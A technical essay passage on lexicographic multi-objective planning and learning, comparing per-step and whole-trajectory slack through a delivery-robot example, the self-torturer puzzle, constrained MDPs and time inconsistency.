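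Many everyday choices are of this kind. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes Quinn's comparison with eating: one more bite gives pleasure and won't make us look fatter, but very many bites will. He says much the same of smoking and moments of idleness. Voorhoeve and Binmore's *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* describes the general form of the argument as a repeatable action with a significant benefit and a negligible drawback. Doing it once more always seems reasonable, yet the drawbacks of many repetitions outweigh the benefits.

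The self-torturer's preferences closely resemble a lexicographic semiorder. When two settings feel the same, the self-torturer prefers the one that pays more, but no amount of money would make up for pain beyond a certain level. Quinn accepted that these preferences are intransitive and held that the self-torturer should pick an acceptable stopping point in advance and stick to it.

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), agree that the self-torturer has to stop but deny that they need a plan. If someone plans to stop at setting 25 but changes their mind and stops at 26, they end up richer and in a condition they still find acceptable, so it is hard to see what was irrational about the change.

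In their view the self-torturer has *vague projects*, such as leading a life relatively free of pain, which no single turn of the dial ruins. Writing a book is also a vague project. The writer has to work on it often enough, but no particular afternoon is essential. Reading one more newspaper article today therefore makes no difference, but a writer who reasons this way every afternoon never finishes the book.

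Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that someone with such a project must meet a requirement over the whole period and has permissions at particular moments. The author's actions must together be enough to produce an acceptable book. At any given moment the author may work on it, even if the newspaper would be the better choice considered alone. The self-torturer must stop somewhere acceptable and may stop at a particular setting even though one more turn looks better. A series of choices can therefore be irrational when no single choice in it is, which they call "top-down irrationality".

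They support this with two cases. In the first, Barry has chronic back pain as bad as one of the dial's settings. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection that will make it imperceptibly worse, and he knows they won't ask again. He may surely accept, even if a self-torturer in equal pain ought to stop. In the second, a self-torturer with amnesia remembers none of the earlier turns and has no reason to expect more. He ends up in agony, yet each choice seems reasonable given what he knew. A robot with per-step slack and no record of past concessions is in a similar position, except that its designer usually knows more choices are coming.

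### Is every step really worth taking?

Other philosophers deny that every turn of the dial is worth taking. Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss one such reply, by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy. Suppose the self-torturer first tries the settings many times in random order and describes each experience. One setting might get the description "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time, and the next setting 4%. The difference is evidence that the extra turn makes the pain slightly worse on average. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that the self-torturer may care only about how the pain feels now, and that descriptions recorded at other times don't create a felt difference.

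Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, treats the puzzle as a version of the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but anyone who accepts this for every grain must call five grains a heap. Most theories of vagueness therefore hold that the principle fails for some grain, though it is indeterminate or unknowable which. Elson says the same about the claim that every turn is worth the money. If a hundred turns together do more harm than good, the average turn does too, so they can't all be worthwhile.

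Elson illustrates this with a version in which neighbouring settings differ slightly but noticeably. Each payment adds 5 units of value, while the pain grows by about a third with every turn. The tenth turn is worth taking because it adds only about 4.3 units of pain, but the eleventh adds about 5.8 and isn't. Real preferences are less precise, so the best stopping point blurs into a range of settings, and he thinks the self-torturer should just pick one. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) makes a related objection: our interest in avoiding pain is graded rather than vague, since less pain is always better.

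Elson argues that the self-torturer needs no separate rule about the series, because judging each step correctly is enough. He admits that the original puzzle, in which neighbouring settings feel exactly the same, remains unsolved. This matters little for a robot, whose priority values are numbers and can differ by any amount. A more serious problem is that his solution works only if the harm eventually outgrows the benefit. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a smoker for whom each cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Every choice is then identical, so under standard theory a smoker with stable preferences should either always smoke or never smoke. They find this implausible, because someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits seems perfectly rational.

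The robot's shortcuts have the same structure, but here the all-or-nothing answer is easier to accept. If saving a minute was worth that risk of a collision on the first trip, and collisions simply add up, it should still be worth it on the thousandth.

Elson's self-torturer stops because the extra pain outweighs the extra money, which requires an exchange rate between them. A lexicographic agent with slack has no such rate, so it can't weigh a minute against the risk, and the robot on the eleven-point dial has no more reason to refuse the tenth step than the first. Its limit has to come from the whole course of action, as Tenenbaum and Raffman's view would suggest, though their view doesn't determine what that limit should be. A designer who sets δ at 0.5 forbids a total loss of 0.51, even if nobody could explain why the extra 0.01 makes the robot unacceptably dangerous.

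## What does whole-trajectory slack permit that per-step slack forbids?

A designer who wants to limit the total loss over a whole course of action can set δ directly, without converting it into a tolerance for each decision. The planner then divides δ among the decisions and can give a large share to one important choice, which the per-step test never allows. It may also do things the designer didn't expect, such as randomizing a choice or accepting a grave loss in an unlikely situation.

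### Planning with a limit on the total

Miura and colleagues describe a method by Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein in which the planner solves a constrained MDP for each objective after the first. The priority objective's value must be at least V₁\*(s₀) − δ, and the planner maximises the secondary objective among the policies that meet this minimum. If there is a third objective, the planner subtracts a second slack from the best secondary value and optimises the third objective subject to both minimums.

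Comparing policies one by one would take too long. With 20 states and three actions in each, there are already about 3.5 billion deterministic policies. Planners use a *linear programme* instead, which maximises one weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums within limits. The unknowns are *visit counts*: x(s, a) is the number of times the agent can expect to take action a in state s, with later visits scaled down by the discount factor. If R₁(s, a) and R₂(s, a) are the average rewards for one such step, the programme is

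maximise Σ x(s, a) R₂(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) R₁(s, a) ≥ V₁\*(s₀) − δ

Further conditions ensure that some policy could produce the counts. No count may be negative, and the visits to a state must equal the discounted arrivals from all states, plus one if the agent starts there. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) sets out this discounted form, in which the counts always add up to 1/(1 − γ). The planner recovers the policy by dividing the count for each action in a state by the total visits to that state. If the agent visits a state 40 times and turns left on 30 of those visits, it should turn left there with probability 0.75.

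Visit counts are useful because both totals are simple sums of them. The totals aren't simple sums of a policy's probabilities, since an early choice changes how often the agent faces later ones. Computers can solve linear programmes in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

### An urgent delivery

Suppose the designer allows δ = 0.1 with γ = 0.99, so the safe per-step limit is η = (1 − γ)δ = 0.001. One delivery in a hundred, at random, is urgent. On urgent deliveries, an underpass with poor visibility saves two hours but adds 0.05 to the expected number of collisions. On the remaining deliveries, the usual shortcut saves a minute and adds 0.001.

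With η = 0.001, the robot refuses the underpass even on its first trip, when its allowance is untouched. The underpass would use only half of δ, but its loss of 0.05 is 50 times the per-step limit. The designer could raise η to 0.05 to allow the underpass, but that would permit the same loss on every delivery. The bound on the total discounted loss would then rise to 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, or 50 times δ.

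The linear programme has no such difficulty. With γ = 0.99 the visit counts add up to 100 deliveries, of which one is urgent and 99 are ordinary. Taking the underpass whenever a delivery is urgent uses 0.05 of the allowance, and the remaining 0.05 pays for 50 ordinary shortcuts. All the figures in this table are discounted averages:

| Limit | Underpass on urgent deliveries | Ordinary shortcuts taken | Minutes saved | Added collisions |
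|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.001 | never | 99 of 99 | 99 | 0.099 |
| δ = 0.1 | always | 50 of 99 | 170 | 0.100 |
| η = 0.05 | always | 99 of 99 | 219 | 0.149 |

With η = 0.05, the added collisions come to 0.149, far below the bound of 5, because this town has few large risks. If the robot could also save time on every ordinary delivery by taking the alley, which adds 0.005 collisions each time, the total would rise to 0.545. No single value of η suits this robot, because any value below 0.05 rules out the underpass and any value of 0.05 or more lets the robot exceed δ.

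Sharing one allowance also gives the robot a reason to refuse shortcuts that save too little time, because each shortcut uses up part of δ that could have saved more time elsewhere. A per-step limit gives it no such reason, since taking one shortcut never prevents it from taking another. The underpass saves 2.4 minutes for every 0.001 of risk and the ordinary shortcut saves one minute, so the planner chooses the underpass first. If the town opened a new shortcut that saved only half a minute per 0.001 of risk, the robot would not take it.

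The cut-off of one minute per 0.001 works like the exchange rate in a weighted sum of safety and speed, but it follows from δ and the available routes, and the designer never chose it. With δ = 0.03, the robot could take the underpass on only 60% of urgent deliveries, and the cut-off would be 2.4 minutes per 0.001. With δ = 0.2, the allowance would cover every shortcut in the example with some left over, and the robot would take a further small risk to save a second.

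### What the per-step rule can cost

According to Miura and colleagues, who cite Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein, the per-step method can produce a policy that is arbitrarily worse than the best one. In Wray's *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* (2019), the loss falls on the lower-ranked objective. Setting η = (1 − γ)δ keeps the total loss on the priority objective within δ, but it also rules out many policies that meet that limit, because they fail the per-step test in some state. The policy that is best for the secondary objective may be one of them.

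The urgent delivery shows that this loss has no limit. If the underpass saved M minutes instead of 120, the whole-trajectory robot would save M + 50 minutes for any M above 50. The per-step robot would still save 99, because the per-step test depends only on the priority objective, and the underpass fails it however much time it saves.

With three or more objectives, such a loss can carry over to later objectives. Suppose the robot ranks battery use below speed and allows five minutes of slack on speed. After the first pass has discarded the underpass, the fastest remaining route for an urgent delivery takes two hours longer, and the planner measures the five minutes from that route. The robot may then arrive 125 minutes later than it could have within the safety budget. Wray warns that such errors can grow without limit down the ranking, because the guarantee holds only relative to the best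 value the planner found.

Planners that enforce δ directly can have the same problem if they only approximate the best priority value. If the planner misses the safest policy and overestimates the minimum number of collisions by 0.02, a robot with δ = 0.1 may end up 0.12 above the true minimum.

The per-step rule is still attractive because it is easy to store and compute with. For 20 states and three actions, the list of permitted actions has at most 60 entries. This matters most for a robot that isn't sure what state it is in, because Wray considers the exact constrained problem unmanageable in that case. He proposes using either the per-step rule or a policy with a small fixed memory instead.

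### Heavy losses in rare situations

Most people would accept some extra risk for an urgent delivery, as in the underpass example, but whole-trajectory slack can also permit much worse conduct. Suppose one delivery in 10,000 could arrive 20 hours sooner, but only by a route on which the robot is certain to hit someone. The visit count for this delivery is 0.01, so taking the route adds 0.01 to the expected number of collisions and saves 12 minutes on average. Ten ordinary shortcuts add the same risk but save only ten minutes, so the planner will give them up in order to use the route where a collision is certain.

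The per-step test would reject this route because a loss of 1 is a thousand times the limit. A stricter kind of whole-trajectory slack would reject it too. Wray distinguishes *initial slack*, which limits the expected loss only from the starting state, from *universal slack*, which applies the same limit from every state. Once the order for the rare delivery has arrived, the planned loss is at least 1, which exceeds a universal slack of 0.1.

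Universal slack permits the underpass but leaves almost nothing for ordinary shortcuts. When an urgent order arrives, taking the underpass immediately uses 0.05, and taking it again on later urgent deliveries accounts for nearly all of the other 0.05. The robot saves about 120 minutes, compared with 99 under the per-step rule and 170 under initial slack. The plan that saves 170 minutes breaks the universal limit because its expected loss, measured from an urgent delivery, is 0.149. A robot that reapplied δ at that moment would therefore choose a different plan.

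A designer can also combine the two kinds of limit. The planner first discards every action that gives up more than, say, 0.05, then solves the linear programme with δ = 0.1 over the remaining actions. The safest action in each state is never discarded, so a solution still exists. The robot may then use the underpass but not the route with the certain collision. This takes very little computation, but the designer has to choose two limits instead of one.

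### Why the best policy may have to randomise

In the delivery example, the robot takes 50 of the 99 ordinary shortcuts. It cannot tell ordinary deliveries apart, so the planner converts the counts into a policy of taking the shortcut with a probability of about 51%. Miura and colleagues give a simpler example, in which an agent chooses once between two paths to a goal. The upper path costs 0 on the priority objective and 1 on the secondary objective, and the lower path has the reverse costs. The slack δ is 0.3.

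An agent that doesn't randomise has to take the upper path, because the lower path exceeds the slack. It incurs a secondary cost of 1 and gains nothing from the slack. An agent that takes the lower path with probability 0.3 has an expected priority cost of exactly 0.3 and an expected secondary cost of 0.7, the lowest that any policy within the slack can achieve.

A per-step test with η = 0.3 would accept the same gamble if it measured the average loss of a random choice, so random choice doesn't require whole-trajectory slack. But lexicographic value iteration, the per-step method, tests each action separately and never mixes them. Miura and colleagues point out that most methods based on weighted sums also produce deterministic policies and so miss the best solution here.

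The agent never needs to randomise in more than one state. If a linear programme has a best solution, it has one in which the number of unknowns above zero is at most the number of equations and limits. Here there is one equation for each state and one limit for the priority objective. Every state the agent visits needs at least one action, which leaves room for a second action in only one state. The delivery robot, for instance, randomises only on ordinary deliveries. It could also avoid randomising by counting ordinary deliveries and taking the shortcut on about every other one. The agent with two paths chooses only once, so it can't alternate between them.

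Randomising has drawbacks. The agent with two paths loses 1, more than three times its slack, in 30% of runs and nothing in the rest. A pathwise budget of 0.3 would rule out the lower path. Unpredictable behaviour can also be dangerous in itself. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a car that changes lanes at random. A deterministic policy is also easier for people to interpret, which Miura and colleagues accept as a reason for wanting one.

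### Why ruling out chance makes planning harder

Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, even though there are fewer deterministic policies than policies overall. Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein showed this for slack, using an earlier result by Feinberg about constrained MDPs. No known method for an NP-hard problem is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

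A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose the robot has three jobs, with no discounting, and δ = 0.1. Each job offers a risky route:

| Job | Added collisions | Minutes saved | Minutes saved per 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 66 | 11 |
| B | 0.05 | 50 | 10 |
| C | 0.05 | 50 | 10 |

If the robot can randomise, the planner starts with A, which has the best rate. Taking the risky route for A leaves 0.04 of the allowance, which the planner uses by taking the risky route for B with probability 0.8. This saves 66 + 40 = 106 minutes on average. If the robot can't randomise, starting with A saves only 66 minutes, because the remaining 0.04 is too little for B or C. Although A has a better rate, taking the risky routes for B and C instead saves 100 minutes and uses the allowance exactly.

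This is the *knapsack problem*, in which a hiker has to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. Choosing by rate works if the hiker can cut items into pieces, and randomising lets the planner do the equivalent with jobs. Without randomising, the planner may have to compare whole combinations of jobs. Each extra job doubles the number of combinations, so 50 jobs have more than a quadrillion.

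A designer could try to repair the per-step rule by giving each state its own tolerance, but choosing those tolerances is also a knapsack problem. In the earlier example, a tolerance of 0.05 for urgent deliveries and zero for ordinary ones would save 120 minutes and stay well within δ, but such a combination is hard to find in a larger problem.

McMahan's algorithm finds a nearly optimal deterministic policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the precision required. It handles limits that must hold in expectation, with certainty, or at every moment. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related approach in which the agent carries an artificial budget and, with each action, decides how much of it to assign to each possible next state. Dividing the budget exactly is as hard as the knapsack problem, so the planner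 rounds the amounts. A small approximation error on the limit is probably unimportant compared with the uncertainty in the collision risks.

### How much difference it makes in experiments

Miura and colleagues compared whole-trajectory slack with lexicographic value iteration, the method that Wray and colleagues introduced, on three kinds of simulated problem.

In the search and rescue problem, a vehicle on a grid has to find one survivor and bring her to safety. One survivor's location is known, but others may be closer. Some locations have a 5%, 10% or 20% chance of holding a survivor. Finishing quickly comes first and saving fuel second. In the racetrack problem, a car can change its speed in each direction by at most one unit per step. Its objectives, in order of priority, are to finish in as few steps as possible, avoid changes of speed, and keep out of unsafe places. In the third problem,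 a hybrid vehicle needs a route between Amherst and Northampton in Massachusetts and a plan for when to run its engine. The map is real but the data are synthetic. Travel time comes first, followed by energy use and the number of times the engine switches mode.

The researchers varied the slack and plotted the resulting costs. In search and rescue, a slight change in the per-step slack η could sharply change both time and fuel. Whole-trajectory slack gave intermediate results that the per-step method missed. The jumps are to be expected, because the per-step test admits an action everywhere as soon as η reaches the loss it causes on the priority objective. The delivery robot's behavior likewise changes abruptly when η reaches 0.001, and then not again until η reaches 0.05. If the designer raises δ instead, the robot adds concessions gradually.

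The two methods differed less on the racetracks. On a track without obstacles, the per-step method failed to give up any time for the other objectives, yet its results on those objectives weren't significantly different from the whole-trajectory method's. On the other two tracks both methods reached similar costs, though the per-step results fluctuated more as the slack changed. The hybrid vehicle showed a similar pattern. With three objectives, even an exact method's results can fluctuate, because more slack on the first objective can improve the best achievable result on the second. The slack on the second is then measured from this better result, which leaves less room for the third.

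These comparisons cover only five problem instances, and equal values of δ and η don't make the methods equally strict, because δ applies to the whole trip and η to a single decision. The shapes of the curves are therefore more informative than the gap between them at any one setting. The curves suggest that whole-trajectory slack gives a designer finer control, but that the loss from per-step slack may be small in a particular problem, even though it is unlimited in theory.

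Exact planning was also more practical than the size of the problems would suggest. The plain linear programme includes every state, and on a 5 × 5 search and rescue grid it solved none of the test instances within an hour and 2 GB of memory. Miura and colleagues avoid this by starting from the initial state and adding only states that the current best plan could reach, with optimistic estimates for the costs beyond them. Their three versions of this search solved between 17 and 28 of the 30 instances in each group. On the open racetrack, with a slack of one step, the fastest version took 26 seconds instead of 813 and explored fewer than 5% of the states. With the same slack on a track where it had to explore more than half of the states, it saved hardly any time. They didn't time lexicographic value iteration, so the experiments don't show how much longer planning takes with the finer control.

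## Which kind of slack do learning agents use?

Learning agents estimate values by trying actions and observing the rewards, whereas the planners described so far know the probability of every outcome in advance. Most lexicographic learning methods use per-step slack, including one whose designers define slack as a limit on the total loss. A few limit the loss of the whole policy instead.

### Tolerances on action values

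The best-known way to learn action values is Q-learning. After taking action a in state s, the agent receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. It then moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a little way towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

With enough experience of every action in every state, the estimates approach the true values.

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári adapted Q-learning to ranked objectives in 1998. Tercan and Prabhu, in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, call their method thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. The designer sets a fixed threshold τ for the priority objective. The agent then clips its estimates at the threshold:

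Q̂₁(s, a) = min(τ, Q₁(s, a))

All actions that reach τ now count as equally good. In each state the agent keeps the actions with the highest clipped value and chooses among them by Q₂. If no action reaches τ, it takes the one that comes closest.

Li and Czarnecki, who applied the method to urban driving in 2019, replaced the threshold with per-step slack. Skalse and colleagues also use per-step slack. Their agent applies it while learning as well, so when it updates Q₂, it takes the maximum only over actions that passed the test on Q₁.

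Skalse and colleagues, however, want a strict ranking, and they prove that the agent learns one if η is smaller than the gap between any two action values in the same state. The designer usually can't know that gap in advance. For larger η, they prove the familiar result that the priority loss is at most η/(1 − γ).

The second objective can fall short of its strictly lexicographic value by at most the same amount, but the third has no such bound. Slack on safety may let the delivery robot take a faster route, and that route might use any amount of battery.

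### Tolerances on the whole policy

Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the numbers that define the policy, often the weights of a neural network. They estimate the gradient, which is the direction of change that would raise the expected total reward fastest, and take a small step in that direction. A tolerance on that expected total is whole-trajectory slack.

The second family of methods from Skalse and colleagues works like this. The program raises the priority total J₁ until it settles at some level k, then maximises the secondary total J₂ while keeping J₁ at or above k − δ. To do so, it maximises

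J₂ + λ(J₁ − k + δ)

and increases the weight λ whenever J₁ falls below the limit. In form this is an expected budget, but δ shrinks to zero during training. Its purpose is technical, since the mathematics requires some policy that meets the limit with room to spare. A designer who wanted a lasting concession would have to hold δ above zero.

Wray, Tiomkin and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints*, arrange objectives in a network instead of a single ranking. An arrow from safety to speed with a slack of δ means that the agent may give up δ of the best safety value to gain speed. They define δ from the starting state, so it is a budget for the whole trajectory. Their learning algorithm, however, enforces a per-step limit η, which the designer can set to (1 − γ)δ to guarantee the total. It replaces the secondary reward with

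R₂(s, a) − β max{0, V₁\*(s) − Q₁\*(s, a) − η}

The agent is penalized only for concessions larger than η. Wray and colleagues calculate how large β must be for the penalty to outweigh any secondary gain.

They tried the method on a real robot in a home. The robot gained a point for each step in a room it was meant to monitor, and lost a point for each step in a room it was meant to avoid and for each step before it reached its goal. Monitoring had the highest priority. Without slack, the robot crossed the room it was meant to avoid, and with a slack of 100 on monitoring it went around. But that slack was per step. If γ were 0.99, the matching whole-trajectory slack δ would be 10,000, while the monitoring totals of any two policies could differ by at most 200. The test shows that slack changes the robot's route as intended, but it gives little evidence about whether the method can keep the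 total loss within a useful limit.

### The agent that never arrives

Tercan and Prabhu use a small maze to show how thresholded Q-learning fails. The direct route to the goal takes two steps and crosses a bad tile, while a detour along the edge takes four steps and avoids it. Reaching the goal is the priority objective and avoiding bad tiles is secondary. The agent receives a priority reward only when it enters the goal. We assume this reward is 1 and γ = 0.99.

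Under the 1998 rule, the agent walks straight over the bad tile. The clipped value shrinks by a factor of γ with each step away from the goal, so only a step into the goal can reach the threshold τ. Everywhere else, the agent takes the fastest route and ignores the secondary objective. Without discounting, every action has the value τ, and the agent has no reason to go to the goal.

Slack fails differently, by letting the agent put off reaching the goal indefinitely. At the start, the direct route has a priority value of 0.99 and the detour 0.99³, or about 0.970, so the agent needs a slack of about 0.02 to take the detour. In the corner next to the goal, it can walk into the wall and stay where it is. This delays its arrival by one step, which lowers the priority value by only 0.01, and touches no bad tile. Each delay is within the slack, so the agent may repeat it at every step. A single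 slack value can permit the detour but not the wall only if γ is below about 0.62, far lower than people normally set it.

A longer maze has four barriers of bad tiles, and going round any of them takes two extra steps. The penalty is 5 for crossing the first or last barrier and 4 for crossing either of the middle two, so an agent with time for two detours should avoid the first and last. No uniform per-step slack produces this policy. Because of discounting, a detour near the goal loses more value than the same detour near the start, so an absolute slack large enough to permit the last detour permits all four. A proportional slack permits either all four or none. A whole-trajectory slack of four extra steps would produce the policy, because the agent would use those steps to avoid the two larger penalties.

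Vamplew and colleagues had already found another failure in 2011, which occurs when rewards or penalties on the priority objective build up along the way, as road tolls do. Thresholded Q-learning compares the threshold only with what the agent still expects to pay and ignores what it has already paid. A driver with a $50 limit who has spent $40 would judge the next road as if the whole $50 were left.

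### Why the Bellman equation fails

Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the value of its best action. This is correct only if the agent then takes that action. In the corner of the maze, the priority estimate is calculated as if the agent will enter the goal on its next move, but the secondary objective gives the agent no reason to do so.

An obvious fix is to base the estimate on the action the agent will actually choose. Tercan and Prabhu tried this and found that the estimates can cycle. While the agent's policy is to enter the goal, walking into the wall seems to delay it by one step, so that action passes the test. As the agent keeps walking into the wall, the action's estimated value falls until it fails the test. The agent then goes back to entering the goal, and the cycle repeats. Adding a margin can stop the policy from switching, but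 the policy the agent settles on then depends on the initial estimates.

The driver's location also isn't enough to decide whether one more toll is acceptable, because that depends on the tolls already paid. Tercan and Prabhu show that including the remaining money in the state turns the toll problem into an ordinary one with a single reward, for which convergence proofs exist.

Their main alternative is a policy-gradient method, the lexicographic projection algorithm. The program raises the priority total until it reaches its threshold, then follows the gradient of the secondary objective. If this direction would lower the priority total, the program turns it towards the priority gradient. Turning it until it is at a right angle to that gradient would be enough if the steps were infinitely small. Real steps can still lower the priority total slightly, so the program turns the direction a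 little further. Small losses can therefore add up over training updates as well as over an agent's decisions. Here the threshold limits them, because the program returns to the priority objective whenever its total falls below the threshold.

In one maze, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy with a 90% success rate when avoiding bad tiles was the priority, but only 4 of 10 did when reaching the goal was the priority. The method improves on thresholded Q-learning, which fails on both kinds of task, but it is not yet reliable. Tercan and Prabhu expect more stable policy-gradient algorithms to do better than the simple one they used.

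### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work hasn't settled on one kind of slack. *LPPG-RL* (2025) also projects gradients but criticises thresholds, because the designer has to know the scale of the rewards and tune the thresholds repeatedly. Its method avoids this tuning and suits a strict ranking, but a designer who would accept 0.1 extra collisions for faster deliveries still has to specify that number. Zhang and colleagues' method, which plans with a known model, keeps a slack for each state.

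In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) trains agents supervised by a program that judges whether they have broken a norm. Despite the symbol, his "δ-lexicographic selection" uses per-step slack, because it tolerates a small difference in expected violations each time the agent chooses an action.

*EvoIdeator* (2026) adds a tolerance to the training of language models that generate research ideas. Each idea is judged on five primary criteria, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. An idea that meets at least four primary criteria earns one point for each primary criterion it meets. Any other idea earns one point for each criterion it meets, primary or secondary. The tolerance is one missed primary criterion per idea, and nothing carries over from one idea to the next. As written, however, the formula can reverse the ranking, since an idea that meets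 all five primary criteria earns 5, while one that meets three of them and all four secondary criteria earns 7.

### Slack that limits side effects

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, make the assigned task the priority objective and the avoidance of side effects secondary. Slack is then the loss on the task that the agent may accept to reduce side effects. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), their example is a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its designers left the rug out of its model. More slack makes this robot more careful, but it makes the delivery robot less careful. They limit the method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, which is sensible when the task always comes first.

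Their slack, δ, limits the total loss over the whole trajectory, measured from the best expected reward at the start. They also show how to find the smallest δ that lets the agent avoid side effects altogether. The program solves the task, solves it again with every action that has a side effect disabled, and takes the difference between the two results. If moving the box takes 20 seconds over the rug and 26 seconds around it, δ is 6 seconds. If the task is impossible without the disabled actions, δ is infinite, and the user has to decide how much delay to accept for a partial reduction in damage.

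The agent must first learn which actions cause side effects. A person can approve or reject its actions, correct it or demonstrate the task, or the agent can explore and observe the penalties. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested these options on a 15 × 15 grid with puddles. A fast move costs 1 and a slow move costs 2, but driving fast through a puddle splashes water, with a penalty of 10 near a pedestrian and 5 elsewhere. They report a significant reduction in side effects across five test layouts. Errors in the learned penalties can make the agent use slack without reducing side effects, but they don't increase the permitted loss on the task, because the method assumes that the agent's model of the task is good enough to find the best policy for it.

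*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to side effects that arise from several agents' combined actions. Its method uses lexicographic Q-learning with slack and outperformed methods without collaboration in two test domains.

### Estimation error as extra slack

When the delivery robot learns its collision risks, errors in the priority values do loosen the limit. Suppose each estimated action value may be wrong by up to ε. The robot might overrate a risky action by ε and underrate the safest one by ε. An action that seems to give up η may then really give up η + 2ε, and the limit on the total loss becomes

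(η + 2ε) / (1 − γ)

With η = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and errors of up to ε = 0.001, the limit rises from 0.1 collisions to 0.3. To keep it at 0.1, the designer would have to subtract 2ε from η, which leaves no slack once ε reaches 0.0005.

That precision is hard to achieve for rare events. To estimate a collision risk of 0.001 to within 0.0005 with about 95% confidence, the robot would need about 16,000 trips on that one route and would collide about 16 times. It could practise in a simulator, but any errors in the simulator would affect its estimates.

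The errors also tend to make the robot choose risky actions, because it looks for the fastest action that passes the test. Suppose it has 20 fast routes that each add 0.002 to the expected collisions, which is twice the slack. It knows the value of the safest route exactly, but its estimates for the fast routes have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.001. Each fast route then has about a 16% chance of passing the test by mistake, and the chance that at least one passes is about 97%. This chance rises with the number of fast routes, because the robot is more likely to underestimate the danger of at least one of them by enough for it to pass.

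If an agent had no tolerance, estimation errors would break even exact ties in safety. Skalse and colleagues therefore keep the tolerance above zero, and warn that if it shrinks faster than the estimates settle, the agent may wrongly reject one of two equally good actions. They mention that rounding the values could serve as the tolerance. In a learning agent, η has to cover estimation errors as well as any loss the designer is willing to accept.

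If the agent can't learn the priority values at all, slack no longer limits anything. In one experiment by Skalse and colleagues, a car had to cross a busy intersection, with avoiding collisions as the priority objective. Agents trained with every method they tested collided about as often as an agent acting at random, yet they still got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues say their algorithms "fail gracefully" in such cases by improving the second objective when the first is too difficult, but a designer who put safety first would probably prefer the car to stop.

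If the limit δ applies to the whole policy and the program misjudges both the best possible total and the policy's own total by up to ε, the loss exceeds δ by at most 2ε, without the division by 1 − γ. But ε is likely to be larger here, because a total over many steps varies more from one run to the next than the result of a single step does.

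## Why does whole-trajectory slack make an agent change its plans?

When an agent plans only once, a limit on total loss counts from the start of the plan. But many agents replan as they go, because their maps go out of date or because looking far ahead takes too much computing. If such an agent applies the same limit afresh from its current position, it may reject its own earlier plan even though nothing unforeseen has happened. This is *time inconsistency*. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues, 2010) describes a decision-maker who works out the best rules for all future steps, then poses the problem again at each of them. The problems are time consistent if the original rules remain optimal in every later problem.

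### A coin toss and a shortcut

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the delivery robot's next job is at A or at B. At either place, the robot can take a shortcut that adds 0.2 to the expected number of collisions. The shortcut saves 10 minutes at A but only 1 minute at B. The designer has set an expected budget of δ = 0.1, and there is no discounting.

Before the toss, the robot has a 50% chance of going to A, so a plan to take the shortcut there adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 expected collisions. That uses the whole budget and saves 5 minutes on average. Using the budget at B would save only half a minute. The best plan is therefore to take the shortcut at A and the street at B.

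Now suppose the robot drops this plan on arrival and works out a new one with the same δ. If it is at A, the shortcut adds the full 0.2, which is twice δ, so the robot can take it with probability at most 0.5. This saves 5 minutes on average. If it is at B, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.5, which saves half a minute on average. A and B are equally likely, so the overall average saving is 2.75 minutes.

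| | Shortcut at A | Shortcut at B | Average added collisions | Average minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the first plan | always | never | 0.1 | 5 |
| Decides afresh on arrival | half the time | half the time | 0.1 | 2.75 |

The robot departs from its plan in both places, becoming more cautious at A and less cautious at B. It loses 45% of the time saved, with no reduction in average risk. If it couldn't randomise, it would take the street in both places and save no time.

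The robot changes its plan because it now takes the average over a different set of outcomes. Before the toss, the safe deliveries at B brought the average down to 0.1. Once the robot is at A, deliveries at B are no longer possible and drop out of the average. Learning where the job is doesn't by itself explain the change, since the first plan already covered both possibilities. Economists often study time inconsistency in people whose tastes change, such as someone who resolves in the morning to skip dessert and orders it in the evening, but the robot still puts safety first and still has a slack of 0.1.

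Shrinking the budget doesn't remove the conflict. With δ = 0.001, the first plan takes the shortcut on 1% of the jobs at A and never at B, while a robot that decides on arrival takes it on 0.5% of the jobs in each place. The conflict disappears only if δ is zero or if it is at least 0.2, which is large enough to allow both shortcuts.

### The refilled budget

In the coin-toss example, deciding afresh wastes time but doesn't raise the average loss, because the robot makes only one choice. When it makes many choices in a row, the loss can grow as well.

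Suppose the robot has 100 deliveries ahead, each with a shortcut that adds 0.1 to the expected number of collisions. The budget is again 0.1. A collision counts the same whenever it happens, but the robot prefers to save time sooner. Its best plan is to take the shortcut on the first delivery and the street on the other 99. If it follows this plan, the total loss is 0.1.

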